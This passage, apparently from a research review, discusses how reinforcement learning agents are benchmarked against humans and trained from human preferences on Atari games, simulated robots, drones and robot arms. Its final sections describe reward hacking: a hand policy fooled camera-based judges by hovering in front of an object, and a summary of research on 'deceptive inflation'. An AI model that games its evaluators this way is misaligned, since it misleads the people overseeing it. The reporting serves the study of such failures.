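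They also found agents scoring points in ways that would never lead to a record. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear after a change of level, so the agent collected the same one repeatedly for the rest of the episode.

DeepMind's Agent57 later beat the usual human reference in all 57 games of a standard Atari set. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) then repeated the case for using world records and compiled them for each game. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) reports that Agent57 has beaten 18 of those records, an agent called MEME 16, and its own agent 24. The table below shows five of the 2023 agent's scores on both scales, using the human references from DQN Zoo.

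| Game | Human reference | World record | Agent's score | Share of reference | Share of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 7,128 | 251,916 | 279,704 | 4,050% | 111% |
| Amidar | 1,720 | 104,159 | 12,996 | 758% | 12% |
| Assault | 742 | 8,647 | 62,026 | 11,894% | 734% |
| Asterix | 8,503 | 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 12,055% | just under 100% |
| Bank Heist | 753 | 82,058 | 1,410 | 189% | 1.7% |

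In Bank Heist, the agent scores nearly twice as high as the reference player but far below the best human player. MEME beat the record there, with 87,793, though it beat fewer records overall. The agent's Asterix result counts as a failure because it is one point short of the record, but Toromanoff and colleagues found that the emulator's score resets to zero at a million, so an agent may be unable to do better.

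*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) renewed the objection to the word "superhuman". It reports that the 2023 agent averages 11,236% of the usual human reference but only 76.67% of record scores, on a version of the records scale that limits the effect of extreme results. No agent reached an average of 80% on that scale.

However, world records are a demanding standard for "human-level". A record is the best attempt submitted, possibly after years of practice, while an agent's score is normally an average over many episodes. Few people could reach 12% of the record in Amidar. Records are a better test of claims that agents have surpassed all human players, but the 2015 references are adequate for the more modest claim that an agent plays better than a capable person with two hours' practice. Neither comparison accounts for how long the agent practised. The 2023 agent trained on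 a billion frames, or more than six months of continuous play at normal speed, and Agent57 used 100 billion, or about 53 years.

### Ordinary players and altered games

An agent can also score highly with a fragile policy. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by making Atari games easier. They stopped the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, and removed the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo. Agents trained on the original games then played the altered ones without further training.

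For comparison, they recruited about 130 people online, at least eight for each of 15 games. They avoided professional gamers, who might do well at any new game and so reveal little about how people adapt. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes.

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which got a new maze. The agents' scores dropped in most games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn directly from the screen, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15.

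The experiment shows that an agent can exceed the human reference without learning what a person would learn from the same game, such as that a road with no moving cars is safe to cross. It does not show that people outscore agents on the altered versions. Everyone played the altered game last, so some of the human improvement may come from extra practice, and IMPALA still averaged more than the professional reference score across a wider set of altered games.

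### Why robot benchmarks seldom include a person

Most simulated robots, including the hopper, have no human score because people cannot set joint torques directly. A simulated humanoid needs more than a dozen torques at every time step. The right torque at one joint depends on what the other joints are doing, which a person at a screen cannot feel. People don't choose the force in each muscle when they take a step with their own legs, either.

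Most papers on simulated robots report a success rate or compare the agent with another algorithm. *ANO* uses the human-normalised score for Atari. For MuJoCo robots it uses the same formula but replaces the human with an "expert", TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2018 that maximises the written reward. A score of 100% means matching TD3. Studies of human feedback also often use an agent trained on the written reward as the target, which shows how much performance an agent loses by learning from judgements instead of from that reward.

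To measure how well a person performs a robot task, researchers first have to give that person a way to control the robot. *Q-OIL* (2026), a study of how people intervene when a robot is going wrong, had participants steer a simulated arm with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller that moved the arm's hand while software worked out the joint movements. Participants watched two camera views, one of the whole workspace and one close to the gripper. The researchers still limited the controls to moving the hand in three directions and opening or closing the gripper, because also controlling the hand's full orientation would have made it harder to intervene promptly and consistently.

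Studies can also measure human performance to compare interfaces. *Few-shot Sim2Real Based on High Fidelity Rendering with Force Feedback Teleoperation* (2025) measured operators' success rates and completion times on seven simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, in order to choose a hand controller for recording demonstrations. The three controllers felt different to the operators but produced similar results. Operators worked more efficiently when told whether the gripper was touching something, even without being told how hard. Because the comparison is between controllers, these measurements don't show whether a trained policy would do better than the operators.

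### People and policies on the same robot task

Some papers make direct comparisons. *Learning to Capture Rocks using an Excavator* (2025) trained a policy to scoop up a rock with a simulated 66-tonne excavator and bring it to a target position. The policy set the speeds of the boom, arm and bucket joints. An attempt succeeded if the rock's centre came within 20 centimetres of the target, both horizontally and vertically, without the cab tilting by more than about six degrees. Episodes lasted a little over eight seconds.

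The policy learned from a written reward that, at each step, penalized distance from the target, energy use, jerky control and tilting, and added five points once the rock was in place. After about 17 hours of training, the policy succeeded in nine of ten test episodes. Two people who tried the task with a keyboard succeeded 80% and 40% of the time.

The difference between the policy and the better player is too small to show which is better. Nine successes out of ten is consistent with a true success rate from about 56% to nearly 100%. Over the last 100 training episodes, the policy succeeded about 80% of the time, the same rate as the better player. It did less well on unfamiliar material, succeeding 80% of the time with new rock shapes and 70% with new soil.

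The policy and the people also had different information and controls. The policy received the exact position of the rock and the force in each joint, and could set any speed up to the limit 60 times a second. The people used a keyboard, which is a poor substitute for an excavator's joysticks. The result is a fair measure of people using that keyboard, but it doesn't show how well an experienced operator would do with proper controls.

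*Teleopit* (2026) reports a similar comparison on a real humanoid robot. An operator remotely controlled the robot's whole body to pick up a bottle and put it in a box, and succeeded in 96 of 100 attempts. Two policies were then trained on recordings of those 96 successes, without human judgements of the policies' own behaviour. ACT, an imitation method, succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, and GR00T N1.7, a general-purpose robot model, succeeded in 19 of 20. With 20 attempts each, one failure changes a policy's success rate by five percentage points, so these results can't rank the policies against the operator, but they do show that both reproduced most of the operator's reliability on this one task.

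### Beating champions with a written reward

The strongest evidence that simulation-trained policies can beat expert humans at physical control comes from drone racing, with a system trained without human feedback. Swift, developed at the University of Zurich, trained in a simulator that rewarded progress towards the next gate and keeping that gate in the camera's view, and penalised jerky commands and crashes. The team used data from real flights to correct the simulator's errors. In races reported in 2023, Swift flew real drones against three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time.

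The comparison was much more even than the excavator's because both sides flew the same kind of drone around the same course. But Swift could react faster than the pilots and had a motion sensor on board, while the pilots relied on video from the drone.

Gran Turismo Sophy, from Sony AI, learned to race cars in the game Gran Turismo. Because people compete in the same simulator, nothing had to transfer to a real vehicle. Its developers wrote a reward function that favored progress around the track and overtaking, and penalized collisions and leaving the course. In July 2021, Sophy's team of four cars lost to four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers by 86 points to 70. After further work by its developers, Sophy won the October rematch by 104 to 52.

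Most of the goal in racing is easy to write down, because faster is better and a computer can measure progress at every moment. Sportsmanship is harder to define, since even human stewards disagree about which driver caused a collision. Sony's researchers used hand-written penalties for sportsmanship too, although people might reasonably collect human judgements for a standard like this.

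## Simulated robots that walk, run, balance and fly

Swift and Sophy beat human champions after learning from written rewards. The simulated robots that learned from human judgements had simpler jobs, and most of them only had to move to the right. Christiano and colleagues trained eight in 2017, all in MuJoCo. In paraphrase, the labellers' instructions were:

| Task | Machine | What the labeller should prefer |
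|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One leg | Centre moves further right; height breaks ties |
| Walker | Two legs | Same rule as Hopper |
| Swimmer | A chain of links in fluid | Middle of the body moves right quickly |
| Cheetah | A two-legged runner, seen from the side | Fast movement to the right |
| Ant | Four legs | Standing upright, or failing that a high body; speed to the right breaks ties |
| Reacher | A two-jointed arm | Tip stays close to a red dot |
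| Pendulum | A pole hinged to a cart | Pole points roughly up |
| Double pendulum | Two poles, end to end, on a cart | Both poles point up, with the cart near the middle of its track |

Contractors labelled six of the tasks. One of the authors labelled Reacher and Cheetah because the team was short of time. At the contractors' usual pace, 700 labels take between 35 minutes and an hour.

### Human labels against scripted ones

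For each robot, the team trained one agent on 700 human labels, others on 350, 700 or 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher, and others on the true reward. They measured every agent by the true reward. With 700 labels, agents nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight tasks, although their progress was less steady.

With 1,400 scripted labels, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, even though the true reward was used to score both groups. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gives better guidance on intermediate steps. The reward model learns to give high scores to any behaviour that usually precedes reward, so a hopper might be rewarded for crouching before a leap as well as for the leap.

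Human labels were usually slightly less useful than scripted ones, ranging from half as useful to equally useful depending on the task. But each task had only one human-labelled run, while every other curve is an average of five runs. Reinforcement learning results vary a lot from run to run, so a gap on any one task could be luck, and the pattern across all eight tasks is more reliable. Hopper's human curve is also irregular because one contractor didn't follow the labelling schedule.

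*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports similar, more recent results for policies trained on fixed recordings, with five runs each. A score of 100 matches a trained expert agent. For a hopper, human labels led to a score of 109.3 and scripted labels to 105.7. On two sets of walker recordings, human labels led to 59.4 and 90.8, and scripted labels to 66.3 and 108.1. Only the gap between 90.8 and 108.1 is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

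### Why people's labels won on Ant

Ant was the exception in 2017, because its human-labelled agent clearly outscored those trained on scripted labels. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the instruction about standing upright. Ant's hidden reward combines speed with a simple bonus for staying upright. If one ant slides quickly on its back while another stands still, the scripted labels may favour the sliding ant, but a person following the instructions has to pick the standing one. The human labels therefore prioritise standing, and a robot that can stand is better placed to learn to walk.

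This advantage came from a sentence in the instructions, and a programmer could have given the scripted teacher the same order of priorities. Christiano and colleagues did not try that, so the result is weak evidence that people noticed something in the clips that a program would have missed. It is better evidence that the English instructions described the goal more usefully than the reward function did, although this depends on one run.

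The instructions differed from the hidden reward on Reacher too. Suppose one arm stays 6 centimetres from the dot for a whole clip, while another spends half the clip at 2 centimetres and half at 10. A reward linear in distance gives both clips the same total, but the labeller was instructed to prefer the arm that stayed at 6 centimetres.

### Scripted labels for walking and running

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three robots from the DeepMind Control Suite: a running cheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged walker. They compared it with Preference PPO, their version of the 2017 method rebuilt around a newer learning algorithm, PPO. PEBBLE received 400, 700 or 1,400 labels, and Preference PPO received 1,400 or 2,100. A scripted teacher supplied every label, and the team averaged ten runs per setting.

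PEBBLE, with 1,400 labels, matched an agent that used the same learning algorithm with the true reward, while Preference PPO did not match PPO with the true reward. Adding PEBBLE's exploration phase to Preference PPO improved its results on both walkers, so that phase accounts for part of PEBBLE's advantage. These averages come from ten runs, which makes them much more reliable than the single human-labelled runs of 2017, but they don't show how well PEBBLE works when people make mistakes in their labels.

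### Behaviours with no written reward

A robot can be trained without human labels if its task already has a written reward. Human feedback is more useful for behaviours that nobody has put into a formula, though the evidence for these is mostly video. Christiano and colleagues taught the Hopper to do a backflip with 900 comparisons and the Cheetah to move forward on one leg with 800, each in under an hour. They gave the feedback themselves, so these results don't show whether people outside the research team could teach such behaviours.

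Lee and colleagues also gave the feedback themselves, using one-second clips and at most an hour of human time. Besides the 50-label backflip, they used 50 labels to teach a cart to swing a pole and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a front leg. They could make the robot wave a different leg by changing their labels, which suggests that the labels controlled the behaviour.

Lee and colleagues also used human labels to correct a behaviour that had a written reward. An agent trained on the Control Suite's reward for walking achieved the maximum score while using only one of the walker's two legs. When trained on 200 human labels instead, the walker used both legs, in a way they describe as more natural. The second agent could not have scored higher than the first on the written reward, so the difference could only be seen by watching them walk.

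Newer interfaces collect preferences faster. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an interface in which a person compares groups of clips instead of single pairs. The researchers used it to teach the Walker to do the splits with 616 preferences in 40 minutes, and the Hopper to do a double backflip with 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes. The double backflip took about two seconds per preference, probably because one judgement about a group gives preferences for many pairs.

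Human judgements can also be used to adjust the style of a robot that already walks. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (Clark, Hejna and Sadigh, 2025) first trains a four-legged robot in simulation on a written reward with five adjustable settings: speed, body pitch and the strength of three gaits. A user then asks for a behaviour such as "playful", and the language model GPT-4 proposes four combinations of settings. The user watches and ranks the four results, which gives six pairwise comparisons, and the software fits new settings to the ranking. The robot needs no retraining because its policy was already trained across the full range of settings.

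Five people each tried this with real feedback for two behaviours. They preferred the result to those of competing methods about 77% of the time, and rated it 5.5 out of 7 on average for matching what they wanted. The alternatives, which included repeatedly correcting the language model in words, averaged between 3.9 and 4.2. Ten behaviours is a small sample, but the users are reasonable judges of the result because the aim was to match their taste.

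*ICPL* (2024) reports a similar division of work for teaching a simulated humanoid to jump. A language model wrote reward functions, and a volunteer picked the most promising of the resulting behaviours in each round. The volunteer passed over an early robot that left the ground by lifting a leg. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped. Seventeen of 20 people preferred the final jump to one produced without feedback.

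*MAPL* (2026) describes preference learning for legged locomotion as relatively unexplored, and attributes this to the number of objectives that walking involves. Its method gets preferences from pretrained models, one for each aspect, such as speed, stability or smoothness. A four-legged robot has also learned to do a backflip from a language model, without human labels.

### Acrobatic flight

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, applied preference learning to drone acrobatics, where timing and smoothness are part of the goal. They work in the University of Zurich group that developed Swift. Their main test was the continuous powerloop, in which a drone flies repeatedly around a vertical circle. They first wrote a reward for it:

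reward = 0.5 × speed along the circle − 3 × distance from the circle's plane − small penalties for jerky commands

This reward provided the scripted labels and the test score. The reward model is an ensemble, as in 2017, but with five networks, and their disagreement now also affects the predicted preferences. Over a clip, the networks' average outputs add up to a total, μ. The standard deviations of their outputs at each step combine into one figure, σ, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The predicted probability that the judge prefers clip A is

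P(A preferred) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a gap measured in standard deviations into a probability.

Suppose two clips of 64 steps have predicted totals of 3.0 and 2.0. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the first clip a 73% chance of being preferred, regardless of the uncertainty in those predictions. In the new formula, a standard deviation of 0.05 at every step gives each clip a σ of 0.4, and the chance is 96%. If the networks' predictions differ more, with a standard deviation of 0.4 at every step, σ is 3.2 and the chance falls to 59%.

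Combining the squares in this way assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which is doubtful because neighbouring moments of a flight look much alike. A network that overrates one will probably overrate the next. If all the errors in a clip went the same way, a standard deviation of 0.05 per step would add up to 3.2 instead of 0.4. The formula therefore probably underestimates the uncertainty.

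Merk and colleagues also added a penalty that keeps the average standard deviation close to a target of 0.05, because the networks can otherwise converge on identical predictions. To encourage exploration, they gave the drone a random bonus that tends to be larger where the networks disagree. Before each round of retraining, the software resets the network that predicts the newest labels worst.

With 1,000 scripted labels, the full method reached an average score of 382.4, or 88.4% of the 432.4 that PPO reached with the written reward. Preference PPO reached 238.9, or 55.2%. Each score is an average of only three runs, and the standard deviations between runs were 81, 191 and 158 respectively. Many runs got stuck after an initial half-flip, so each average depends heavily on how many of the three runs got past it. The full method may be better than Preference PPO, but three runs are too few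 to establish by how much.

They are also too few to show which change helped. Merk and colleagues credit the new formula and the exploration bonus with the largest gains. On the drone, the new formula raised the score from 238.9 to 281.0, adding the bonus lowered it to 153.9, and adding the resets raised it to 382.4. On the Control Suite's two-legged walker, the formula and the bonus helped, but the resets slightly lowered the average. The full method scored 815 there, compared with 719 for Preference PPO and 931 for PPO with the written reward.

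In a separate experiment, one person trained a policy to perform the powerloop by comparing pairs of 1.25-second clips. The annotator saw 1,064 pairs and gave 1,000 usable answers. Training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The annotator had also written the reward, and chose the final policy from the saved versions. This policy has no score comparable to the 88.4%, which came entirely from scripted labels.

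Merk and colleagues then checked how often the written reward would have given the same answers as its designer. Leaving out 76 ties, the two matched on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

The team sees this as a limitation of written rewards, since people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, including qualities like smoothness that are hard to compute step by step. That is probably only part of the explanation. The reward includes penalties for jerky commands, which an annotator cannot see directly. The software also chose many of the pairs because its networks disagreed about them, and those pairs are likely to be closer in quality than pairs drawn at random. Some of the answers may also have been inconsistent. With one annotator and no measure of how often that person would repeat an answer, it is impossible to tell from the 60.7% whether the reward was poor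 or the annotator was inconsistent.

Merk and colleagues also loaded the policies onto a real 220-gram drone without further training, and it flew continuous powerloops with all four: the policy trained on the written reward, the Preference PPO policy, and the new method's two policies, one trained on scripted labels and one on human labels. Because the Preference PPO policy succeeded too, the large difference in average score did not separate success from failure once the team had picked the best version of each policy. They then trained a policy to fly a vertical figure of eight from human preferences alone, without changing the settings, and the real drone flew that too.

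### Whether any robot was superhuman

In 2017, OpenAI described the results of its experiments with Christiano and colleagues as "strong and sometimes superhuman". The phrase covered both the robots and the Atari games, but no robot result supports the claim of superhuman performance, because the team did not measure human performance on any of the eight MuJoCo tasks. They told the Atari labellers to play each game for five minutes before judging it, but the robot labellers only watched. The most impressive robot results were the Ant trained on human labels and the agents that slightly outscored those trained on the true reward, and both are comparisons with other trained agents.

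For most of these robots, a human score for comparison would have been hard to obtain. The pendulum is an exception, because balancing a pole on a cart takes only one control, a push to the left or right, and a person could have tried it with a joystick.

Lee and colleagues did not measure a human performer either, nor did the studies of the splits, the expressive four-legged robot or the jumping humanoid. The omission is more noticeable in the drone study, because people do fly acrobatics. In *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, an earlier version of that study, Merk and colleagues wrote that comparisons allow a system to learn beyond the evaluator's own skill level. This is plausible, but neither version reports how well the annotator or any other pilot could fly a powerloop.

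*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) aims to capture what expert pilots know about good handling. Its agents flew simulated fast jets and learned to follow another jet, chase one that was flying erratically and approach a runway. But scripted teachers supplied all the preferences, because labels from real pilots would have been costly and difficult to organise.

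In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) used human judgments to train agents to drive a simulated car. GPT-4 writes a set of reward functions, and an agent trains on each. Ten people then each compare 20 pairs of videos of the resulting agents, and GPT-4 modifies and combines the more successful functions for the next round. New judges evaluated the final agents, and the researchers converted the judges' choices into Elo ratings.

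On a simulated humanoid running task, the method's best agent had a rating of 1586, compared with 1407 for an agent trained on the standard expert-written reward. Given that gap, judges should prefer the first agent about 74% of the time. Nobody performed the task, so the comparison with a human is again a comparison with a reward function that a person wrote.

For driving, the researchers recorded an expert using a driving simulator. The expert ranked first with a score of 1586 and the trained agent was close behind with 1575, so judges would be expected to choose each about equally often. However, the judges watched clips of 30 to 40 seconds, and the gap was much wider in longer tests on new roads. With a different landscape and similar traffic, the expert completed all 1,500 steps of every episode, while an agent retrained there with the same reward function averaged 1,146. In heavier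 traffic, the expert completed all 1,000 steps and the agent averaged 135.

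## Simulated robot arms and hands

A robot arm that has to close a window is harder to judge from video than a running robot, whose performance is visible in almost any second. This is because the window stays still for most of an attempt, and an untrained arm may never reach it. Two short clips of such an arm often differ only in the angle of a joint, so a person has little reason to prefer either one.

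### Doors, drawers, windows and cubes

Many of the experiments use Meta-World, where the arm opens or closes doors, drawers and windows, presses buttons or pushes blocks. Another simulator, robosuite, has tasks such as Lift, in which the arm raises a cube from a table, and Can, in which it moves a drinks can into a bin. Each attempt at these tasks either succeeds or fails, and success usually comes at the end of the attempt.

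Many of the tasks also have stages. Hejna and Sadigh (2022) point out in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* that nobody can give feedback on where the arm should take a block until the arm has learned to grasp it. Until then, every clip shows a failure of some kind. They found that PEBBLE's opening exploration, which gives walking robots varied movements before the first question, made little difference on arms, probably because an arm that merely moves in new ways seldom grasps anything.

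To choose questions, the software usually picks the pairs of clips on which its reward networks disagree most, but these clips often look identical to a person. Late in one window-closing run, for example, a PEBBLE question showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. A scripted teacher can name the better clip however small the difference.

Researchers have therefore relied on large numbers of scripted labels for simulated arms. PEBBLE used up to 50,000 labels for a single Meta-World task, compared with 1,400 for the four-legged walker. At three to five seconds per label, 50,000 labels would take a person between 42 and 69 hours.

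### Starting from other tasks

Hejna and Sadigh reduced this number by starting from a reward model already trained on other tasks. Tasks for the same arm have a lot in common. Opening a drawer and closing a door both begin with reaching for a handle, so labels for one task are also informative about the other.

Before the new task begins, the software trains the reward model on scripted labels from ten other tasks, using the meta-learning method MAML. Ordinary training would look for one set of weights that fits all ten tasks. MAML looks for weights that fit each task well after a small adjustment to that task. If ψ stands for the starting weights and Lᵢ for the cross-entropy loss on the labels of task i, one adjustment gives the weights

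ψ − α∇Lᵢ(ψ)

where ∇Lᵢ is the slope of the loss and α sets the size of the step. Pretraining chooses ψ to minimise the sum, over all the tasks, of the loss after that adjustment:

Σ Lᵢ(ψ − α∇Lᵢ(ψ))

Then the new task starts, and answers about it arrive in batches. After each batch, the software resets the reward model to its pretrained weights and fine-tunes it on all the answers so far. The arm practises with this reward model, using the same learning algorithm as PEBBLE. A version that continued from its latest weights instead of resetting generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method.

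Hejna and Sadigh tested this on six new Meta-World tasks with a scripted teacher and five runs per task. They used one twentieth as many labels as PEBBLE had, which came to 200 for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few labels, but Hejna and Sadigh's arm reached a success rate close to 100% on almost all tasks. It eventually matched an agent trained on the written reward on every task except button pressing.

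The 20-fold saving does not count the labels used in pretraining. Each of the ten earlier tasks had 25 variations with 6,000 scripted labels each, or 1.5 million labels in total. These labels took no human time, and the same pretrained model served all six new tasks. But pretraining relied on reward functions already written for each of the ten earlier tasks, and much of the recorded behaviour came from Meta-World's hand-scripted expert policies. The method therefore saves labels on a new task for a laboratory that has already solved ten similar ones.

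Hejna and Sadigh also moved policies from simulation to a real Franka arm, again with scripted labels. When reaching for two target positions, the arm stopped an average of 6.1 and 5.6 centimetres away, compared with 10.5 and 12.9 for PEBBLE. This was clearly better, but still outside the 2.5 centimetres the paper requires for a successful reach. When pushing a block to two targets, the arm missed by an average of 18.8 and 5.6 centimetres, where success required 5 or less.

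### With a person answering the questions

Limiting the number of labels to a hundred or fewer made it practical to ask a person. Hejna and Sadigh first had to change the procedure because their labeller struggled with the questions, which were pairs to compare. They let the labeller skip pairs, chose half of the Meta-World pairs at random instead of by disagreement, and let the arm practise for longer between batches so that its behaviour had time to change.

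One expert, who knew both the method and the benchmark, did all the labelling for the two Meta-World tasks. The budget was 64 questions for closing a window and 100 for closing a door, including any the expert skipped. Sessions took about 45 minutes for the window and an hour for the door. In each, the expert trained four policies side by side, two with the pretrained reward model and two with PEBBLE.

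With the pretrained reward model, the expert was able to teach the arm to close the window, which PEBBLE failed to learn at all. The pretrained model also made the questions easier to answer. It already rewarded touching objects, so the clips soon showed the arm acting on the window, and one of the last questions was a choice between a closed window and an open one. The expert skipped fewer pairs of clips than with PEBBLE and agreed with the written reward more often.

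The result for closing the door was less clear, because PEBBLE also made real progress on that task. An arm can shut the door by slamming into it, but the pretrained reward model favoured grasping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh list this among their method's limitations, since earlier tasks can bias the reward model towards behaviour that the new task doesn't need.

Two runs per method with one expert labeller can show that the approach can work, but not how reliably. A slightly broader test used four people, all familiar with robot learning, on a two-jointed arm that had to reach a target. With 48 answers per policy, the pretrained model beat PEBBLE for all four people. Results worsened when a person agreed with the written reward on less than about 75% of the pairs.

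### Human labels for lifting and placing

Arm tasks also strain the assumption that every moment of a clip counts equally. If an arm carries a can smoothly and then drops it, most people will judge the clip by the drop. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replaced the plain sum of rewards with a weighted one:

score of a clip = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

Here r is the reward for a step, which may depend on everything in the clip up to then, and w is the step's weight, or importance, which depends on the whole clip. The weights add up to 1. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns both r and w from people's answers.

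Suppose one clip has four steps with rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −2, and the arm drops the can in the last step. The other clip shows an idle arm and scores 0. With equal weights, the first clip scores −0.125, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the idle arm is only 53%. If the drop has a weight of 0.7 and the other steps 0.1 each, the first clip scores −1.25 and the chance rises to 78%. The software uses the weights only to interpret people's answers, and trains the arm on the unweighted rewards.

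Kim and colleagues tested the model on Lift and Can with labels from people. The policies learned offline, from recordings of human operators steering the arm. One set of recordings for each task came from a single skilled operator and the other from several operators of mixed ability. The success rates are averages of eight runs:

| Task and recordings | Written reward | Older reward model, human labels | Preference Transformer, human labels |
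|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, one skilled operator | 96.8% | 84.8% | 91.8% |
| Lift, several operators | 86.8% | 91.0% | 86.8% |
| Can, one skilled operator | 74.5% | 68.0% | 69.7% |
| Can, several operators | 56.3% | 47.5% | 50.5% |
| Average | 78.6% | 72.8% | 74.7% |

Human labels came within four percentage points of the written reward on average, a good result for tasks of this kind. The new model contributed little to this, since it led the older one by only about two points, while individual runs typically varied by four to nine. The paper's abstract says that earlier approaches fail to work with human labels. That isn't true of these arm tasks, though it is closer to true for a four-legged robot finding its way through mazes, where the new model averaged 49 and the older one 20. The new model probably helped less on the arm tasks because their recordings already showed people doing the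 task, which left less for a reward model to work out.

The table compares the results with those from a written reward. The human operators only provided recordings, so the comparison doesn't show whether any policy lifted a cube more reliably or faster than the person who demonstrated the task.

### Bad recordings and several questions at once

Recordings of an arm doing badly are much easier to get than demonstrations. Muslimani and Taylor's pretraining method labels random movement with the lowest reward. Their tests included five Meta-World tasks: hammering a nail, locking a door, unlocking a door, opening a drawer and opening a window. Their software also trains the policy briefly on the random movement, so that the first clips anyone judges show something else. Bad recordings from a different task can also help. In one test, the recordings came from a partly trained policy trying to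 open a drawer, which scored only 15–20% of what a fully trained one did. They helped about as much with opening a door as recordings from the door task did.

A scripted teacher provided all the labels in these arm experiments. Human participants judged only the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, and even those sessions took 60 to 90 minutes each.

Another problem with longer tasks is that one attempt can be better in one way and worse in another. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, give the example of a robot putting toast on a plate. In one attempt it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. People give inconsistent answers when asked which attempt is better overall. In the paper's method, the annotator watches two attempts from start to finish, names the qualities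 that matter, such as speed or hygiene, and picks a winner for each.

The reward model then gives every recorded attempt a separate score for each quality. The policy learns to copy all the attempts, good and bad, with their scores as an extra input. After training, the user sets the scores to high values, and the policy produces the behaviour it learned to associate with them.

Two of the six tasks were simulated, both adapted from robosuite. In one, the arm had to put a piece of bread and then a can into the right boxes without dropping them. Annotators answered five questions about each of 70 pairs of attempts, giving 350 labels. The resulting policy succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 4% for a policy that copied the original recordings. A policy trained on 350 answers to a single overall question reached 79%, but with only three runs each, the difference between 79% and 84% is too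 small to show that either kind of question works better.

The other task gives better evidence for asking separate questions. The arm had to place a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but the recordings only showed fast placements on the left peg and slow ones on the right. With 100 pairs and separate labels for speed and peg, the policy combined the speed of the left-peg recordings with the destination of the right-peg ones. It always succeeded and took 253 steps on average, compared with more than 390 for the policies trained on one overall question.

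Torne and colleagues describe their method as learning from human annotators, but they don't specify who compared the simulated attempts. A program could have answered every question in the simulated tests, since speed, order, drops and the choice of peg are easy to compute. These tests also used a fixed list of qualities, so they didn't evaluate the part of the method that lets people name their own.

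The evidence from human feedback comes from four tasks on real arms, where the policy was a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The simulated tasks used small networks trained from scratch, so the paper doesn't test preference training of a vision-language-action model in a simulator. On the real arms, people compared 295 pairs of attempts at plating toast and gave 1,477 judgements under 41 names. Average success over the four tasks was 75%. The best alternative, which copied the original recordings and the policy's own successful attempts, reached 37%. Other robotics research that Torne and colleagues cite gets preferences from a vision-language model instead of people, in some cases for each substep.

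### The hand that only seemed to grasp

All of these methods assume that the judge can see whether the arm has done its job. That assumption failed in one of the experiments OpenAI described in 2017, where a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object and a person compared clips filmed by a single camera. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object. This looked like a grasp on a flat image, so the person preferred those clips and training reinforced the behaviour.

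This is a case of reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing the task. The reward model had fitted the evaluators' answers correctly, but the answers were wrong because the picture contained no information about depth. OpenAI's team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators estimate how far away the hand was.

A scripted teacher that reads the positions of the hand and the object directly from the simulator would not have made this mistake, so experiments with scripted labels can't reveal this kind of failure.

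### When the judge sees only part of the scene

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, modeled what training does when the policy has full information about the situation but the judge has only an observation, such as a camera image. The judge gives a probability to each situation that could have produced the image, and values the clip at the average return across those situations, weighted by probability. Standard training treats this estimate as the true return.

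An example with invented numbers illustrates this for the robot hand. Suppose that a real grasp is worth 10 and hovering in front of the object is worth 0, but the two look the same on camera, and the judge takes such an image for a real grasp 80% of the time. The believed return is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 in both cases. If the hand visibly fumbles half of its real attempts, for a return of 0, a policy that tries to grasp has a true average return of 5 and a believed average of 4. A policy that always hovers has a true average of 0 but a believed average of 8, so training favours hovering.

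Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the judge overestimates the policy's behaviour more than the best policy's. The term describes the size of the error and doesn't require intent to deceive. Their other category, overjustification, means giving up true return to look good. Suppose the hand always grasps successfully and can hold the object up to the camera, which takes one point's worth of time. Doing so lowers the true return from 10 to 9 but raises the believed return from 8 to 9, because the judge no longer doubts that the grasp succeeded, so training favours holding the object up.

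They prove that if training produces a policy worse than the best one, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and observations that always show the same situation in the same way.

The remedy they study is to include the judge's beliefs in the reward model. In the example, the software would no longer conclude that hovering is worth 8. It would conclude only that

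0.8 × (value of a grasp) + 0.2 × (value of hovering) = 8

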